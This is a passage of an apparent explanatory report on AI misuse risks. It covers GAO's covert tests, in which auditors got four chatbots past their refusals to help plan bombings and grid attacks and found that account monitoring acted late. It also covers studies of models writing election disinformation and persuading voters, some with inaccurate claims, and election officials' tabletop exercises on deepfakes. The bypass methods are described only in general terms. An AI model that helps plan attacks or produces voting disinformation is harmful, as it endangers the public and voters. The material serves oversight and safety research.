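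Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, had asked GAO to look into malicious uses of commercially available AI. GAO chose the two scenarios with experts' help. It then used survey and web-traffic data to pick the four most-used American chatbots as of April 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The auditors randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and called them A, B, C and D in the report, so readers can't tell which company's product gave which answers.

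The auditors tested the consumer versions available that spring, which Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. When a chatbot refused a request, they used common methods to get past its safeguards. They put together a plan from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience.

The auditors agreed with experts on which parts of the plans they could check safely, then checked those parts through research, interviews and site visits. They modified some checks for safety and left some instructions untested. The tests used real requests, safeguards and answers, but the auditors had to rely on expert judgement for the last step, in which an attacker acts on the answer.

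GAO has used covert tests for decades, though normally on the government. *Use of Covert Testing to Identify Security Vulnerabilities* (GAO, 2007) describes a team, created in 2005, that tested federal agencies at the request of Congress. In one operation, investigators with counterfeit documents carried radioactive material across the northern and southern US borders. After each operation, the team told the agency about the test, shared the results and, if necessary, suggested remedies.

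The chatbot study is unusual for GAO because it tested private companies' products. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said this is why the report makes no recommendations, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

### How good were the plans?

GAO judged the plans "largely viable". Each chatbot suggested a method and a location, and three also suggested when to attack. Walsh said experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attacks would have an effect.

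The plans also contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps, physical barriers a chatbot had overlooked, and a proposed date that did not match a scheduled event. Walsh said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that the grid plans had some errors but the bomb plans were "free of hallucinations". The wrong date seems to contradict this, because only the two chatbots in the bombing scenario gave exact dates, but Walsh may have meant only the technical instructions.

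GAO concluded that its auditors "could have caused grave harm" if they had been malicious and had carried out the plans. It acknowledged that the success of a real attack would depend on circumstances beyond the information it had obtained. An attacker with a competent plan would still have to get materials, do the work and avoid the police, and Walsh himself pointed out that a chatbot can't go out and buy the materials.

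### What the companies' monitoring did

OpenAI switched off account bans for AISI's tests of GPT-5, so those tests could not check whether bans would stop a real attacker. GAO's auditors could have had their accounts banned, which makes their tests some of the first public evidence on whether monitoring works in time.

One company suspended an auditor's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* appears to place both removals in the grid tests. The auditors could not tell whether the removals were a safety measure or a fault. Either way, removing an answer does little good once the user has read or saved it.

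Twelve hours is not long for a company to notice a pattern and have a person review it. A late suspension could still be useful in a real case, because a plan takes time to carry out and the company could alert the police. But the tests weaken the assumption that a company would ban an attacker before they had a plan.

### One failure in one test, or three in 325?

OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the tests and found that three fell short of its policies. FedScoop reports that Walsh described a similar count in a GAO video interview, without naming the company. He said the company's representatives had told GAO that, of more than 300 responses, a third were harmless answers, a third were refusals, and a third steered the user towards something less dangerous. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh said, but he added that GAO had still got the information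 it was after.

Both counts can be correct, because OpenAI counted responses and GAO counted plans. Three failures in 325 is less than 1%, but repeated requests raise the risk. If each request had an independent 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who made 325 requests would have a 96% chance of getting at least one. Some of the harmless answers may also have been useful in the plan, which a review of each response on its own could miss.

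GAO's count is more relevant to the risk from a persistent attacker, while OpenAI's is more useful for deciding what to fix, though it depends on the company's judgement of its own product. The same problem would arise in a test about chemical weapons, where many individual questions have legitimate uses.

### What four tests can establish

MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests covered only one point in time, were too few for statistical significance, and did not support comparisons between chatbots. Random assignment prevented the auditors from matching a chatbot with the scenario they expected to suit it, but it could not make the comparison fair because each chatbot was tested only once, in one of the two scenarios. Any difference between two chatbots could be due to the scenario, the auditor or luck.

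Four tests are too few to show that such attempts nearly always succeed, even though all four did. If attempts succeeded only half the time, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance of four successes in four tests. The auditors were also experienced investigators, and a beginner might have needed longer or given up.

The small sample matters much less for GAO's main finding, which is that each product's safeguards can be bypassed. One success per product is enough to show this, and GAO had one for each. Mediafax's *Patru platforme de inteligență artificială au generat planuri pentru atacuri teroriste* (2026), a Romanian report that draws on CBS News, says Anthropic accepted that a determined user could get dangerous content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, and that the company also said it could not verify GAO's results.

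The study is weaker evidence about chemical weapons, because some filters cover only one subject. A test on chemical weapons might have been as quick as GAO's, or much slower if the company's filters cover chemistry.

### Did the chatbots help more than a search engine would?

Anthropic's strongest objection is that GAO had no comparison with people who used only the internet, and so did not measure uplift. GAO replied that such a comparison would have value, but that it had not set out to measure whether chatbots made the planning faster.

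That defence is reasonable for a study meant to describe how people could misuse AI, but it does not fit well with how GAO presented the result. GAO says on its website that the information "wasn't new" but that the chatbots combined it into viable plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months". GAO measured the hours, but it had no comparison group to show how long the same auditors would have taken with a search engine.

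The claim could still be true. Language models are good at finding and combining scattered information, and novices in the computer-based biology trial gained a lot on tasks of that kind. But in Amazon's study of written attack plans, people who used a model did not produce materially better plans than people who used the internet. GAO's auditors also had investigative experience, which would have made them faster with either tool.

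OpenAI raised a related objection, saying GAO did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what came from the auditors, outside research and GAO's own analysis. Without that separation, the quality of the finished work does not show how much ChatGPT can do by itself.

GAO replied by pointing to further detail in its methods description, and said that ChatGPT had eventually provided information that someone could use in an attack. The reply supports the finding that the safeguards failed, but it does not establish how much of each plan's quality came from the chatbot. GAO's title leaves this open by saying that the testing "used" the platforms to create plans, whereas FedScoop's headline says that the chatbots produced the plans themselves.

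### Have the companies fixed the problem?

All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had tested older models, and GAO acknowledged that its results applied only to the versions available at the time. The report came out around six months after the tests, so its results were already dated.

OpenAI offered the most specific evidence of improvement. It gave a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests that had produced the 325 responses. The model generally refused more of them or offered safer alternatives, and it refused the requests that had led to the three responses OpenAI considered failures. Nobody outside the company has verified these results.

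Even if the figures are right, replaying old requests is an easy test. The auditors adapted to the older model's answers, and a person who met a new refusal would try something else. If the old requests fail in OpenAI's check, the model has changed, but other requests might still work. Giving the auditors another 12 hours with the new model would have been a better check.

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, objected to the kind of account GAO had used. It said it moderates accounts according to risk, and that paid accounts based in the United States are lower risk than free or foreign ones. That may be true on average, but someone planning an attack in the United States could buy a subscription, and has a reason to if paying leads to weaker checks. The payment may leave a record that helps the police afterwards, but it would not have blocked the answers GAO received.

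In an October letter, months after the tests, Anthropic asked GAO for any further detail it could share, so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. The request suggests that Anthropic still lacked what it needed. GAO sensibly withheld the prompts and techniques from the public because they could help others repeat the tests, but that doesn't justify keeping them from the developer whose product failed. GAO evidently discussed the prompts with at least one company.

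Walsh told Cybernews that there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish anything at all. The published version gives Congress a clear warning and attackers little practical help, but customers can't use it to choose a better-protected chatbot.

### Covert and cooperative testing

AISI and CAISI usually test with the developer's agreement. Rozen and Godoy's *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* describes how the Trump administration extended the American arrangement to those three companies, allowing government scientists to examine their unreleased models.

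| | GAO's covert tests | Cooperative tests |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The version that the public uses | Often an unreleased version, sometimes without safeguards |
| Bans and monitoring | On, and applied as they would be to any customer | Sometimes off, so that testing can continue |
| What testers see | Only what appears on the screen | May include filter scores, internal rules and the developer's monitoring tools |
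| Finding the cause of a failure | Difficult | Easier, because testers can examine one safeguard at a time |
| Fixing weaknesses | After the public has had access | Can happen before release |
| Developer's consent | Not needed | Needed |

A covert test examines the product as sold, including any mistakes the developer made when releasing it. A cooperative test can easily miss such mistakes. In the test of GPT-5.5, for example, a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final safeguards. In a covert test, the developer also can't turn testers away or give them special treatment, because it doesn't know who they are.

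Covert testers can't see a company's internal records. GAO's auditors could tell that the chat histories had been deleted, but not whether a safety system had deleted them. An engineer with access to the company's records could probably have found out quickly. The auditors also couldn't tell whether a filter had nearly blocked an answer or whether an account had come close to suspension.

The two methods would work better together. After a covert test, GAO could give each developer the times of its test conversations and ask what the monitoring system had detected, when, and whether a person had looked at it. This would extend the briefings GAO gave federal agencies in 2007. The developer could then fix any problems, and GAO could test again with a new account. GAO would depend on companies to share their records voluntarily, because it has no general right to demand them.

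Independence is another reason to keep covert tests. Officials at CAISI now report informally to an office of the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and the White House had already told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. GAO answers to Congress and does not depend on the companies for access. A senator who wants new safety laws requested this study and now cites it to support them, so GAO's work is not free of politics either. Her claim that a major AI-assisted attack is a matter of "when, not if" unless Congress acts goes well beyond GAO's evidence, because the auditors tested only what four chatbots would provide. They did not study how many people want to carry out such an attack or how many the police would stop.

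## Will AI models write election disinformation, and can they change votes?

GAO's auditors had to get past refusals before any chatbot would help them plan an attack. Someone who asks for election disinformation may not be refused, because a false news item or an angry post from an invented voter looks much like ordinary writing. "Election interference" covers three separate questions: whether a model will write the material, whether readers will take it for human work or believe it, and whether it changes opinions or votes. Researchers know most about the first question and least about the material's effect on votes.

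### Will a model write it?

In August 2023 the White House backed a public red-teaming exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. More than 2,000 people tried to get chatbots from several AI companies to break their own rules, and political misinformation was one of the targets. Because the participants wrote their own requests, the exercise was better for finding weaknesses than for comparing models.

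To compare models fairly, researchers must give each one the same requests. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2024) introduced DisElect, a set of 2,200 requests for material that could serve a disinformation campaign in Britain. Most of the team worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The institute, AISI and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public research funder, supported the work.

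Half of the requests were for false information about when, where or how to vote, and half were for invented claims about 50 members of Parliament. The requests covered each stage of a campaign, from the first news item to the social media accounts, posts and replies that spread it. The team added 50 harmless questions about elections and gave the full set to 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024. A language model then classified each answer as a refusal, evasive, incoherent or compliant.

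Most of the models complied. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro openly refused more than 10% of any group of requests. Across all 13 models, the refusal rate was 12.4% for claims about politicians and 6.8% for false voting information, although a wrong polling date can directly make someone miss the vote. These rates may be slightly high, because when the team checked 100 answers by hand, only 84% of those the software had labelled refusals were refusals. The five oldest models gave most of the evasive and incoherent answers, probably because they could not do the task.

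All three models refused more often when asked to write as a right-wing voter than as a left-wing one, and more often when the target was a Labour politician than a Conservative. Blocking one side's propaganda more than the other's could itself give one side an advantage in a campaign. Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some of the harmless questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered those but still refused many of the malicious requests, so a model can refuse to write some disinformation without refusing to discuss elections.

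It is unclear whether a model should refuse every request in DisElect, and Williams and colleagues do not claim that it should. A resident's complaint about a changed voting date is disinformation only if the date has not changed, and the model may be unable to check. Account monitoring may work better here than refusals, because a single complaint looks innocent and the misuse becomes apparent only when there are many, such as a hundred from a hundred invented residents.

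The team used one wording for each type of request and no jailbreaks, so a determined user would probably have got more disinformation from the models. It did not test Claude, and all 13 models are now old. Newer evidence is less direct. AgentHarm has no separate category for elections. In persuasion trials from 2025 and 2026, recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI argued for whatever political position the researchers gave them. Those trials are weak evidence of whether the same models would invent a polling date, because arguing for a policy is ordinary advocacy.

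### Can readers tell who wrote it, or whether it is true?

Williams and colleagues also showed disinformation to 2,340 people in Britain, in three experiments of 780. Each participant saw items from one model mixed with an equal number written by people, and marked each item as human or AI. For nine of the 13 models, participants marked more than 50% of the AI items as human, the rate expected from random guessing being 50%. The highest rates were for Llama 3 (62%) and Gemini 1.0 Pro (59%). On average, participants marked these two models' items as human more often than they did the human-written items.

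The models did worse with local material. When Londoners judged items about a false change to a local voting date, neither leading model beat the human writers. Foreign propagandists have long struggled to sound local, and the models of early 2024 had not fully solved that problem. However, the participants knew that some items came from AI and were looking for signs of it, which people scrolling through social media usually don't do.

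Readers may think a person wrote a text and still not believe it. Williams and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 697 people scored 0.92 at recognising false tweets written by people and 0.89 at recognising those written by GPT-3. This older model was therefore slightly better than people at misleading readers, but readers still recognised most of its false tweets. A false claim may be harder to spot in a long, well-argued conversation than in a short tweet. AISI's later trials tested such conversations.

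AI's clearest advantage for a propagandist is its low cost. The team estimated that ten news articles a day would cost about $4,500 a month from a commercial content service and 30 cents a month from Gemini. These figures exclude the cost of everything after the writing, such as running accounts that platforms don't remove and getting people to read the articles.

### How far can a conversation move an opinion?

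*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is AISI's largest persuasion study. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, participants talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

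The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by about 12 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9 for Grok 3. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, a 2024 review, had suggested that dialogue may shift political views more than fixed messages do. In the experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than its written message.

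Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring a model's arguments to information about each voter, a common worry, added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence did much more, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Training a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies also did much more than tailoring. It raised the effect of a version of Llama small enough for a laptop from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama's weights are public, so a propagandist could avoid most safeguards.

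The same methods tended to make the models less accurate. Fact-checking software, which the team validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the models' claims as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, that share was 62% when the model was told to use facts and 78% under other instructions. The team estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would raise the effect to 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, and that nearly 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

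The falsehoods were probably a by-product rather than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims in a conversation did predict how persuasive it was, and a model that keeps adding claims seems to run out of true ones.

Most of GPT-4o's effect had faded after a month, but 36% to 42% remained, which is a large share for a conversation of a few minutes.

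### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

A 12-point shift is hard to judge without knowing how large a shift a skilled person could produce. In June 2026, researchers from AISI and several universities published a comparison, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The revised version, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), includes a follow-up survey. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations with a person or a model, without being told which. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

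The human persuaders were experienced and had strong reasons to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

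| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. No individual persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

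The models' advantage came from speed and volume. A debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while a model produced almost 300 words in under a second. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the coached debaters matched them in persuasiveness. This limits how far the result extends to spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 300 words at a glance.

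Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt their partner had lied. Accuracy varied widely between the models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the truthfulness of persuasive AI will depend more on the people who build and deploy it than on its audience. That seems right for private conversations, where no opponent or journalist is there to object.

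In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

In September 2026 the team surveyed participants again. In the political experiments, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3) five to ten months after the conversations. The survey detected no remaining effect from the human persuaders and no effect on a new donation. The AI's remaining effect suggests that participants hadn't only been telling researchers what they wanted to hear, since that would be unlikely to produce an effect months later. But the size of the drop shows that most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months.

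### From opinions to actions

Elections depend on what people do, and a change in their opinions is a poor guide to their actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The conversations took about seven minutes and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

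The models and methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their minds, but the worst of eight for getting them to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

For an election, this suggests a possible effect on turnout. A campaign can gain a vote by converting an opponent or by getting a supporter who would have stayed at home to vote. A trial that measures only opinions would miss the second kind of gain. However, signing a petition online is much easier than going out to vote, and the experiments did not measure turnout.

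They also did not ask people to choose between candidates. A study by Lin and colleagues in *Nature* (2025), which AISI's researchers cite, found that conversations with AI can shift voters' preferences. But stating a preference in a survey is not the same as voting, and many voters are more loyal to their party than to their view on a single policy.

### Did chatbots mislead voters in 2024?

These experiments used models instructed to persuade, but most voters who ask a chatbot about politics are looking something up. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports AISI's study of these voters around the UK general election of 4 July 2024. In a survey of 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the election, 32% of chatbot users said they had used one to research politics or current affairs,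 equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters. Another question gave a lower figure, with 9% naming chatbots as a source of political information, compared with 54% for television.

Of the people who had used chatbots this way, 87% found them accurate and 40% felt the chatbots had influenced their voting intentions. Most of that 40% said the chatbots had encouraged them to vote. People can misjudge what has influenced them, and a survey cannot show what they would have done without a chatbot.

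The team therefore ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. In the main trial, participants researched topics such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or an internet search engine. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, and these changes were almost exactly the same size in both groups. The chatbot users were slightly faster.

Studies in the United States broadly agree. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey asked people about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no outside help, but not substantially more than Google users. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californian voters a chatbot that drew on the official voter guide for the November 2024 ballot. Compared with a traditional digital guide, the chatbot improved voters' answers to detailed questions and reduced their overconfidence.

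One AISI result seems to conflict with its persuasion trials. When Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive, it changed participants' beliefs no more than the ordinary version did. But the participants were researching rather than arguing, the questions were largely about facts, and the comparison was with another chatbot. Information from an ordinary chatbot or a search engine also changed people's political views in this study, which left less room for the persuasive version to have a larger effect.

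### From a shift in opinion to votes

The share of people who change sides after a 10-point shift on an agreement scale depends on where they started, so it isn't necessarily 10%. Suppose ten residents rate a plan for longer library hours and each rating rises by 10 points. If they all started at 20, they all still oppose the plan, but if they all started at 45, they all now support it. An estimate of changed votes therefore needs the share of people who switched sides.

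Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, provide such a figure. In one of their American experiments, a conversation with Claude raised support for a policy on university fees by about 13 percentage points, or 13 extra supporters per 100 people. From there, the steps to an election result multiply:

votes changed = voters × share reached × share who keep talking × share who change sides × share of the change left on election day

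The table applies this to a million voters in two invented cases. In the first, a campaign invites people to talk to its chatbot, and few accept. In the second, someone slants the popular chatbots that people already use for political questions, but only slightly, so that users don't notice.

| Step | Campaign's own chatbot | Slanted popular chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Share reached | 20%, or 200,000 people | 13%, or 130,000 people |
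| Share who keep talking | 2%, or 4,000 | All 130,000, since they began the conversation |
| Share who change sides | 13%, or 520 | 3%, or 3,900 |
| Share of the change left after a month | 40%, or 208 | 40%, or 1,560 |

The 13% reach comes from the UK survey, the 13% effect comes from the American experiment, and the 40% is close to the share of the effect that remained after a month in AISI's 2025 trials. The other figures are guesses. The table also counts every changed opinion as a changed vote, which overstates the effect because few people choose a party based on a single policy.

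The campaign's chatbot changes about 200 votes in a million. If all of them came from the main rival, the gap between the two would change by twice that number, which could decide only a very close contest. The slanted chatbots are less than a quarter as persuasive but change more than seven times as many votes because they already have an audience. Nearly all 520 changes might last if the campaign's conversations took place the day before the election, but AISI's follow-up suggests that only about one in seven, or roughly 75, would last if the conversations took place ten months earlier.

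Chen and colleagues made a fuller estimate in dollars, which included the cost of getting people's attention. They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would be useful but hard to achieve at scale, because getting large numbers of voters to talk to a chatbot is much harder than buying more advertisements.

### Why the field may differ from the laboratory

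Several features of these trials make AI look more powerful than it would be in an election. Participants were paid and had nothing competing for their attention. In real life, many would never open the chat window, and those who did could close it. Participants also usually heard one side, whereas voters hear from rival campaigns, which may have equally good models and partly offset each other's influence. For one set of issues, AISI's researchers chose positions with moderate initial support, which left room for opinions to move. Voters' feelings about a well-known candidate may be much harder to shift.

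The results also depend on what the chatbots are compared with. Chen's team found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements and a video of a teacher describing his own experience. AISI's debaters and canvassers could only type, which is not how most of them normally work. A canvasser who was less persuasive than Claude by text might do better in person, and a friend might do better still.

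Other features make the trials understate the danger. Most people had only one conversation on each issue, but a daily chatbot user could encounter the same slant hundreds of times, and nobody has measured whether the effects accumulate. The conversations were not timed to reach people just before a vote. The models are also improving.

Chen's team criticises OpenAI for assessing its o1 model mainly by asking people how persuasive messages seemed, because such ratings rarely match how much a message changes minds. AISI's before-and-after measurements are much better evidence. A still better test would randomly assign real voters to be offered a chatbot conversation or not, then check public records of who voted. This would include people who ignored the offer, whom the laboratory trials leave out.

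### Is the danger exaggerated?

Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) support a strong case for scepticism about AI's threat to elections. Propagandists have struggled to get readers' attention, not to produce text, and cheaper writing doesn't solve that problem. People who ask chatbots political questions come away better informed, and most political use of AI is mundane. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that finding information, writing and working on documents make up 89.5% of what users ask for in political conversations, on subjects that include taxes and courts as well as elections. The persuasive effects are large at first but small by the next year. AISI's own *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* says that worries about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated".

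But the institute's remark is about ordinary chatbots that get facts wrong by accident, not people who set out to persuade, and the institute warns in the same article that models are becoming more persuasive. The argument about attention is also weaker for a company that owns a popular chatbot, or for anyone who can influence its answers, because users come to the chatbot themselves. The 13% in the UK survey dates from 2024, and chatbots have spread a great deal since. Even the dull requests in the 2026 study give a chatbot many chances to slant its description of a tax or a court ruling.

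The sceptic is probably right for now about campaign chatbots and large numbers of AI-written posts. The evidence is much less reassuring about a widely used chatbot with a hidden slant, because nobody has tested the effect of a small bias over months of daily use.

False voting information can keep people from voting without changing their opinions. If a message with the wrong date arrives the evening before the election, its effect has no time to fade. In DisElect, models openly refused requests for false voting information less often than requests for smears against politicians. The persuasion trials did not cover such messages, and researchers could not ethically test them on real voters. The damage depends on how quickly election officials notice a false message and get the right date to the people who saw it.

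## How do governments rehearse AI interference in an election?

Election officials can practise spotting and correcting false messages in a tabletop exercise, where they work through an invented crisis together and decide what to do as each new event arrives. The organisers may use AI to fake a recording. They already know that the software can do this, and want to find out whether the people who receive the recording will doubt it, check it and get the truth to voters quickly enough. The exercise tests offices, platforms and newsrooms rather than AI models, so a county can do well even if every chatbot on the market would write the false message.

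### An exercise in Arizona

On 15 and 16 December 2023, the office of Adrian Fontes, Arizona's secretary of state and top election official, held an AI exercise in the city of Mesa. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute that helped run the exercise, reports that participants came from 14 of the state's 15 counties and included election staff, computer specialists, police and emergency managers. Most sat in ten teams of eight to ten people, each given the name of an invented county.

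The teams first spent a limited budget on protections such as backup phone and internet connections, or training against phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). In the attacks that followed, emails and texts that seemed to come from the state's election security office asked for login details. A recording in a state official's cloned voice told counties to keep polling places open because of a nonexistent court order. Photographs on social media appeared to show an election official involved in a crime. The organisers had made the fakes with free or cheap AI tools that needed no special skill.

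If the recording is fake and a county obeys it, the polls stay open without legal authority, and a court may later have to decide whether the late votes count. But ignoring a real order would turn away people who had a right to vote. The safest response is to call the official back on a number the county already has, which takes a minute if staff know where to find it.

At the end of each day, the teams discussed what they had learned and what they should have prepared. The organisers mostly waited until the end of the second day to reveal which material was fake. By then many participants were asking callers for credentials and checking messages in group chats with the secretary of state's office and the police.

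That change is encouraging, but people who receive one strange message after another soon learn to doubt everything, and in a normal week nearly every instruction that reaches a county office is genuine. Including some odd but genuine instructions would have tested whether staff could tell them from the fakes or had only become more suspicious. Another weakness was that teams that spent part of their budget on anti-phishing training did not face the phishing attack, so the exercise assumed that the training works.

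The FBI, OpenAI and Microsoft were among the participants and observers at Arizona's first statewide election security tabletop exercise, according to the Arizona Secretary of State's *Arizona SOS holds first in a series of Statewide Elections Security Tabletop*. The organisers later wrote a training document, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *In Arizona, election workers trained with deepfakes to prepare for 2024* (2024), and the Brennan Center and its partners published a planning guide for officials elsewhere. In May 2024, Secretary of State Fontes's office held an exercise in which journalists played election officials. A speaker used a local reporter's public LinkedIn page to make a false story of fraud, with a picture of the reporter in an orange jumpsuit, according to News From The States' *In role-playing elections officials for a day, journalists grapple with AI trickery* (2024).

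Officials disagree about which attacks are plausible. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* (2024) reports that tabletop participants thought attackers were unlikely to fake instructions from the state, because policy changes go through official channels. But Arizona built one of its main scenarios around such an instruction. Official channels protect a county only if its staff refuse instructions that arrive any other way, even when a familiar voice gives them late on election day.

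### Europe's tests of the platforms

In Europe, the main exercises have tested social media companies and regulators. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and, where possible, reduce the risks their services pose to elections. On 24 April 2024, six weeks before the European elections, the European Commission held what it calls a stress test. It invited Meta, TikTok, X and others to take part voluntarily, as Kroet (2024) reported for Euronews.

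The European Commission's *Commission stress tests platforms' election readiness under the Digital Services Act* (2024) says that platforms, national regulators and civil society groups worked through fictitious scenarios based on past interference. The scenarios included deepfakes, networks of fake accounts, harassment meant to silence people, false information about how to vote, and hacking in support of disinformation. Participants found gaps in the platforms' procedures and in their cooperation with one another. The Commission's announcement does not identify any gaps, so the public cannot check whether anyone closed them before the vote.

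Germany's regulator for the act, the Bundesnetzagentur, held a similar test with the Commission on 31 January 2025, about three weeks before the federal election. According to the Bundesnetzagentur (2025), Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X took part, along with national authorities and civil society groups. They had agreed on procedures at a round table a week earlier. They then practised those procedures on simulated breaches of the law, tried out the platforms' reporting channels and rehearsed exchanging information. The Bundesnetzagentur's announcement does not mention AI.

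The regulator's president, Klaus Müller, said the same day that his agency was "well prepared". He was judging his own organisation, too soon for any careful analysis of the results, and his statement is little evidence of how ready the platforms were. The timing also limited what the test could achieve, because in three weeks a company can correct a contact list or a reporting form but can hardly rebuild the software that detects fake accounts. Democracy Reporting International's review of the election lists the misuse of AI, disinformation and irregularities in paid political advertising among the prominent problems. This does not show that the test failed, since nobody knows how the platforms would have performed without it.

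### American exercises before the 2026 midterms

For years the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is separate from the AI testing centre at NIST, was the main federal organiser of such exercises in the United States. Its annual national exercise, Tabletop the Vote, brought together federal, state and local officials and private companies. The seventh, held over four days in August 2024, covered how to prepare for, detect and recover from cyber and physical incidents (CISA, 2024).

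In February 2025 CISA paused all its election security work pending a review and put 17 election staff on leave (Newsday, 2025). In March the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, wrote to state officials that they could still get tabletop exercises (Votebeat, 2025). But in November state and local officials still needed to know which services CISA would provide in 2026 (OPB, *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections lead to midterm*, 2025). Another federal team, the Election Security Group, had helped states work through scenarios in earlier election years. By mid-May 2026 there was no public sign that it had started work (Homeland Security News Wire, *For the First Time in a Decade, the Next Election Could Be*, 2026).

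Some federal help continued. CISA took part in an exercise in Rhode Island on 1 May 2026, in which local officials played polling staff, reporters and voters. The Rhode Island Department of State's *Rhode Island Election Officials Participate in Training Exercises Ahead of 2026 Election* (2026) lists misinformation, emergencies and technical faults among the simulated crises, but does not mention AI.

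Many officials spent 2026 preparing for threats other than AI interference. Wire's *Poll workers train for FBI, National Guard scenarios ahead of midterms* cites a survey in which at least 71% of local election officials had prepared for possible disruptions, including demands for access to voting machines and changes to postal services. In Pinal County, Arizona, whose recorder had called the 2023 exercise "eye-opening", staff practised what to do if federal agents came to the polls, according to Mint's *America’s election officials are ready for trouble*. Minnesota's leaders twice met officials from other states at closed conferences to discuss worst cases, according to Scripps News' *How officials are preparing for Election Day disruptions* (2026).

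The Daily Beast's *Secret Prep for Trump Election Doomsday Revealed* (2026) describes a two-hour session for Senate Democrats in July 2026 that featured AI-generated videos, but this was a party exercise, not a government one. Officials have good reason to rehearse whatever they consider most likely, but scenarios involving federal agents leave less time for ones involving cloned voices. The new scenarios also make a federal agency an awkward host, because participants would be planning their response to the federal government.

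### What real operations look like

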